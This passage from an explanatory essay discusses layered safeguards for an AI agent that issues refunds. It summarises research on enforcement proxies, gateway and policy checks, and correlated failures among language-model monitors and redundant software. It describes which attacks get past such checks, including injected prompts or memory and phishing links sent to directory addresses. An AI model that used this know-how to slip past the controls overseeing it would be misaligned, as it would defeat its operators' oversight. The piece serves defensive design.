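- **Bad numbers.** A refund of minus $1,000 would lower the total. NaN, the special value that got past an early version of ScopeGate, would be worse, because the total would become NaN and no later refund would ever exceed the limit. The form check has to reject both.

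If the processor's reply gets lost, the enforcer should keep the amount in the total until someone finds out whether the refund went through. It also needs a clock that the policy service can't set, or an attacker who controlled that service could move the date forward whenever the daily limit was reached.

The limit also needs its own administrator, because anyone who could edit both the refund policy and the enforcer's settings could raise the limit before changing the policy. If an attacker controls the enforcer itself, the limit offers no protection, and only a cap at the card processor would help.

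### A ceiling that only the owner can raise

The narrowing rule can also apply when one program enforces two sets of rules. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, published in August 2026 by Millstone, Akidau and colleagues at Redpanda Data, describes a version called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement. A proxy between the agent and its tools applies two policies. The data's owner sets the maximum access, and the agent's builder can only reduce it. The proxy checks the agent's request and removes protected records and fields from the reply.

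If S is the owner's policy, A is the agent's policy, and T is the set of exchanges with the tool that the rules allow, the main result is

```
T(S and A)  ⊆  T(S)
```

In words, everything the agent may do under both policies was already allowed under the owner's policy alone. The proof depends on five conditions:

1. The platform identifies the agent without relying on the call's arguments, and every request and reply goes through the proxy.
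2. The rules and the facts stay fixed during a decision, and the proxy refuses any call that the owner's policy doesn't permit.
3. Restrictions combine correctly. If each policy adds a filter to a search, the search must apply both.
4. When the proxy removes or lowers a value in a request to change something, the request becomes more restrictive.
5. The facts come from a trusted source, and a call that is waiting for approval can't change or run twice.

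The fourth condition is easy to overlook. If a proxy removed the amount from a partial refund request to make it safer, a card processor that treats a missing amount as a full refund would pay out more money. Refusing the whole request is safer than editing it, unless someone has checked how the tool handles the edited version.

Millstone and colleagues tested the proxy with imitation versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two programs that companies use to track work and requests. They ran each of 71 tasks three times under each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials. The main comparison covered four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, all with six data-handling rules in their prompts, and added the proxy in half the trials.

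A trial counted as a trace failure if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. The proxy reduced trace failures from 57.6% of trials to 0.2%. When each group of related tasks was weighted equally, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). Forbidden changes, which matter most for tasks like refunds, fell from 5.5% of trials to none.

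The agents also finished less of what users asked for, with unweighted task fulfilment falling from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of this drop was intended, because in 12 of the 71 tasks the user asked for something that the policy refused or held for approval, and the agents with the proxy fulfilled none of those. With the proxy, agents did useful work safely in 58.9% of trials, up from 22.0%. Only five tasks should have passed through the proxy unchanged, which is too few to estimate how often it would obstruct ordinary work.

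A bug in the imitation software also broke the third condition during the test. It mishandled the combined search filters in 116 trials of the main comparison, and in 65 of those it made the search broader than it should have been. Excluding all 116 trials changed the estimated reduction only slightly, to 40.5 points. But the bug was outside the proxy, so a reviewer who read only the policies would have missed it.

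The experiment tested a trusted boundary against an untrusted agent. Both policies ran in the same proxy, and the threat model excluded a compromised proxy and malicious policy authors. The results are good evidence for enforcing rules outside the agent, but they don't show how well a local limit would protect the shop if the policy service were compromised.

### What the second check can see

Defence in depth means having several protections, so that one can fail without causing a disaster. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recommends it for AI safety because no single technique is reliable enough. Darapaneni and colleagues complain that everyone recommends layers but "nobody says what a layer is worth". For the shop, a local check is worth having if it has access to the facts that make a refund wrong, doesn't fail on the same refunds as the policy service, and removes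 more risk than it adds.

The enforcer has data on how much it has paid, when, and to which cards, but not on who placed an order. If it got the order record from the policy service, a compromised service could send a false one, and the enforcer would approve the refund even with a full copy of the rules. An enforcer with a full copy therefore needs its own connection to the order database.

One important fact, which card made the original payment, may be easier to get. If the card processor lets the holder of the payment key look up that payment, the enforcer can check that the refund is going to the same card. "Refund only the card that paid" would make an excellent local limit, because the rule rarely changes and the policy service can't alter the processor's records. A compromised policy service could still approve unwanted refunds, but it couldn't send them to a thief's card unless the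 thief had bought something with it.

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, measured how much each check adds to the ones before it. In their design, an action runs only if every check permits it. They generated 2,000 artificial requests, including 1,093 attacks of eight kinds, and ran them through each of six configurations. The first checked the requester's role and access to restricted data. The second also checked that the requester and the data belonged to the same tenant (one of several organisations sharing a system). The third, the full policy, added a minimum trust level for delegated requests and a risk score. The last three added a signed credential for the requester, an attestation report that the worker machine runs the expected software, or both.

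| Checks in force | Attacks blocked, of 1,093 | Legitimate requests refused, of 555 |
|---|---|---|
| Role and restricted data | 737 (67.4%) | 0 |
| Also tenant | 790 (72.3%) | 0 |
| Full policy | 815 (74.6%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| Full policy with credential, attestation or both | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |

The full policy stopped 78 more attacks than the baseline, and the tenant check, a single comparison, accounted for 53 of them. The credential check stopped eight more attacks that satisfied every policy rule, because it tested something the rules didn't cover. The attestation check stopped the same eight, but only because the generator always paired a bad credential with altered software.

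Ali and colleagues then generated the two faults separately. Across ten sets of requests, 92 attacks with one or both faults got past the policy. The credential check caught 61, the attestation check caught 58, and together they caught all 92.

The other 270 attacks succeeded in every configuration. They used permitted tools and data within the right organisation, and the harm was in a prompt, a document or the agent's memory, which none of the deterministic checks examined. Another signature would not have stopped them. The pattern makes sense, but the percentages are weak evidence about real attacks because Ali and colleagues designed both the attacks and the rules.

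They found a similar pattern on AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday agent tasks. Their gateway checked whether the user's request or the organisation's directory contained each destination, and whether the user had asked for high-risk actions such as deletion. It blocked 523 of the 588 attack goals they could test and allowed every call needed for 91 of 97 ordinary tasks. One kind of attack got through by sending a phishing link to a colleague whose address was in the directory. The test replayed the benchmark's reference calls, so it doesn't show how a live agent would respond to a refusal.

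### Failures on the same requests

Let p be the chance that the policy service wrongly permits a forbidden refund, and q the chance that the local check does. The chance that both do is

```
P(both fail) = pq + covariance
```

The covariance is zero if the two checks fail independently, and positive if they fail together more often than by chance. The probability that both fail equals the product of their failure rates only when the covariance is zero.

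If each check fails on 1% of forbidden refunds, independent checks both fail on 0.01%. But perhaps 5% of the refunds are hard, each check fails on a fifth of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each check still fails on 1% overall, since 5% of 20% is 1%. Even if the two fail independently among the hard refunds, the result is

```
0.05 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 0.2%
```

That is twenty times as often as with independent checks. The covariance is 0.2% minus 0.01%, or 0.19%. Neither check influences the other, but the same refunds are difficult for both.

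An attacker can beat these averages by choosing which refunds to request. Someone who knows which refunds are hard to judge can request only those and get past both checks about once in 25 attempts.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved a general version of this result. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's answer. They define the difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), as the share of all possible programmers whose program would get x wrong. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs, this gives

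```
P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ
```

Programs written separately fail independently on average only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. In one illustration with invented difficulty values, a vote among five programs reduced failures about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred-thousandfold if the programs had failed independently.

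The formula gives an average over possible pairs of programs, so a particular pair can do better. Two programs that fail on entirely different inputs never fail together, and a shop can aim for this by choosing its second check deliberately.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

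Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. The program had to detect when three points lie on a straight line, which happens when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The student with the most experience of such systems also made several of the shared mistakes.

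Knight and Leveson caution that they tested one small problem and that other programs might behave differently, but language models also seem to share mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a vote among five of them achieved less than half the improvement that independence would have allowed. If one model writes the policy engine and another writes the enforcer's copy, both will probably contain some of the same bugs.

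Testing can also make two programs more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between them. If the shop used the same sample refunds to debug both copies, any remaining mistakes would be ones those samples can't reveal in either copy.

### Two policy engines in one service

Oathpost, the control system Shaw also used to compare four enforcers, already uses a second copy of its policy logic. Its policy service runs every request through two engines, one written in Python and the other using Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy evaluator. If the engines give different results for which rules a request breaks, the service returns an error instead of a decision.

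To find out how well this works, Shaw made 350 versions of the engines and their shared code, each with one small change, such as reversing a comparison or deleting a condition. Of these, 343 loaded and gave a result, and Shaw ran them on 1,539 test cases.

The engines disagreed on at least one case for 228 altered programs (66%), so the service would have refused to decide similar requests. Another 86 (25%) went undetected in every case, though an unknown number of those changes did not affect what the program did. Most of the rest caused an error or prevented the policy from loading.

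A disagreement on one case doesn't mean the service would notice the fault quickly. The typical fault in the first group affected 127 of the 1,539 cases, but 17 faults affected only one case each. A shop could run an engine with one of those 17 faults for months before a request triggered it.

The two engines also share some code, including the parts that interpret file paths and network addresses. A mistake there can cause a common-mode failure, in which one fault defeats both checks. Shaw altered this shared code in 108 ways. In five cases, both engines gave the same wrong answer, and the tests caught the error only because a person had written down the correct answer. Another 38 alterations went unnoticed. The comparison also ignores changes that the policy makes to a request, such as removing an access key from its arguments. Seven altered programs affected only those changes, and the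 service would still have returned a decision.

Two engines therefore catch many programming errors, and the enforcer can stay thin. But both engines evaluate the same policy file, so if somebody deletes the rule about the original card, both will approve card-77. They also run in the same service, so one attacker could control both. A full copy in the enforcer avoids this shared control if somebody else administers it. To guard against the deleted rule, somebody would have to write the policy twice.

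### Checks that work differently

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two checks of different kinds overlapped much less than two of the same kind. Yang used 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which a system should block 560. One check compared each action's text with 174 pattern rules. The others were language models that judged whether the action was acceptable.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both | Prediction if independent |
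|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Text rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

These figures count a referral to a person as a catch. Choosing models from different companies helped little. Yang also added rules about cloud services to the text rules. On their own, the expanded rules missed about a fifth fewer actions, but any three of the models would already have stopped all of the newly caught ones. A check's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to the other checks.

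The formal tests of whether the text rules and the models fail independently were inconclusive, so Yang doesn't claim that they do. Nobody tried to evade the checks, and an attacker who knows the text rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions they weren't designed for. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists whether an agent's protections fail independently enough as a key unanswered question.

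A daily refund limit has a good chance of still working when the refund policy fails, because it only adds up money. A mistake in the rule about the original card doesn't affect the addition. A second copy of that rule would be more likely to repeat the mistake.

Even so, errors in the enforcer and the policy service could share a cause. In the sofa example, one developer read the amount as cents and another as dollars. If the enforcer counted a $150 refund as $1.50, its $2,000 limit would let through $200,000. The policy service might well misread the same refund. The enforcer can catch such an error by comparing its total with the amounts that the processor reports.

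### Drift, refused refunds and false confidence

A second set of rules can drift out of sync with the first, as can the copy of the refund limit in the shop's schema. Because both sides must approve a refund, drift is more often a nuisance than a danger. A full copy would be a frequent nuisance because staff would have to make every rule change twice, whereas a daily limit might change only once a year.

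If the enforcer downloaded its limits from the policy service to prevent drift, an attacker who controlled the service could raise them, which would defeat their purpose. The shop can instead have an automatic test warn staff when a new policy conflicts with a local limit, and leave a person to make any change to the limit.

Two checks can also refuse more legitimate refunds than one. If each wrongly refuses 1%, together they refuse between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. More overlap means fewer customers are wrongly refused, but also that the second check stops fewer additional attacks.

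Stricter checks can refuse many more legitimate requests. When Ali and colleagues lowered the risk threshold from 75 to 60, the policy blocked 92 more attacks but refused 77 more of the 555 legitimate requests. A daily limit set above the total for the busiest normal day should refuse very few. However, a hijacked agent could use up the limit with refunds that the policy allows, so that honest customers have to wait. A smaller limit for each customer would make this harder.

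The shop can hold refunds above the limit for a person to release. That person must use a route that the policy service doesn't control, or a compromised service could release the refunds itself. The person also has to check the refunds properly. Millstone and colleagues warn that tired approvers can end up approving calls without checking them, and suggest reviewing the policy when the number of held calls rises.

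The most serious objection is that a local limit can make people careless. A manager might postpone fixing the policy service because the enforcer allows only $2,000 a day, though that adds up to $730,000 a year. An attacker who took $300 a day might never reach the limit, and the shop would notice only by comparing its payments with the orders. A local limit gives the shop more time to discover a break-in, so the shop also needs an alarm and someone to respond to it.

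A developer might also remove a rule from the policy service because they think the enforcer covers it. To guard against this, the shop can run its sample of forbidden refunds through the policy service with the local limits switched off, to see which refunds only the local limits would stop. It can also run the sample through the enforcer with a dummy policy service that approves everything, to see how much money a compromised policy service could move.
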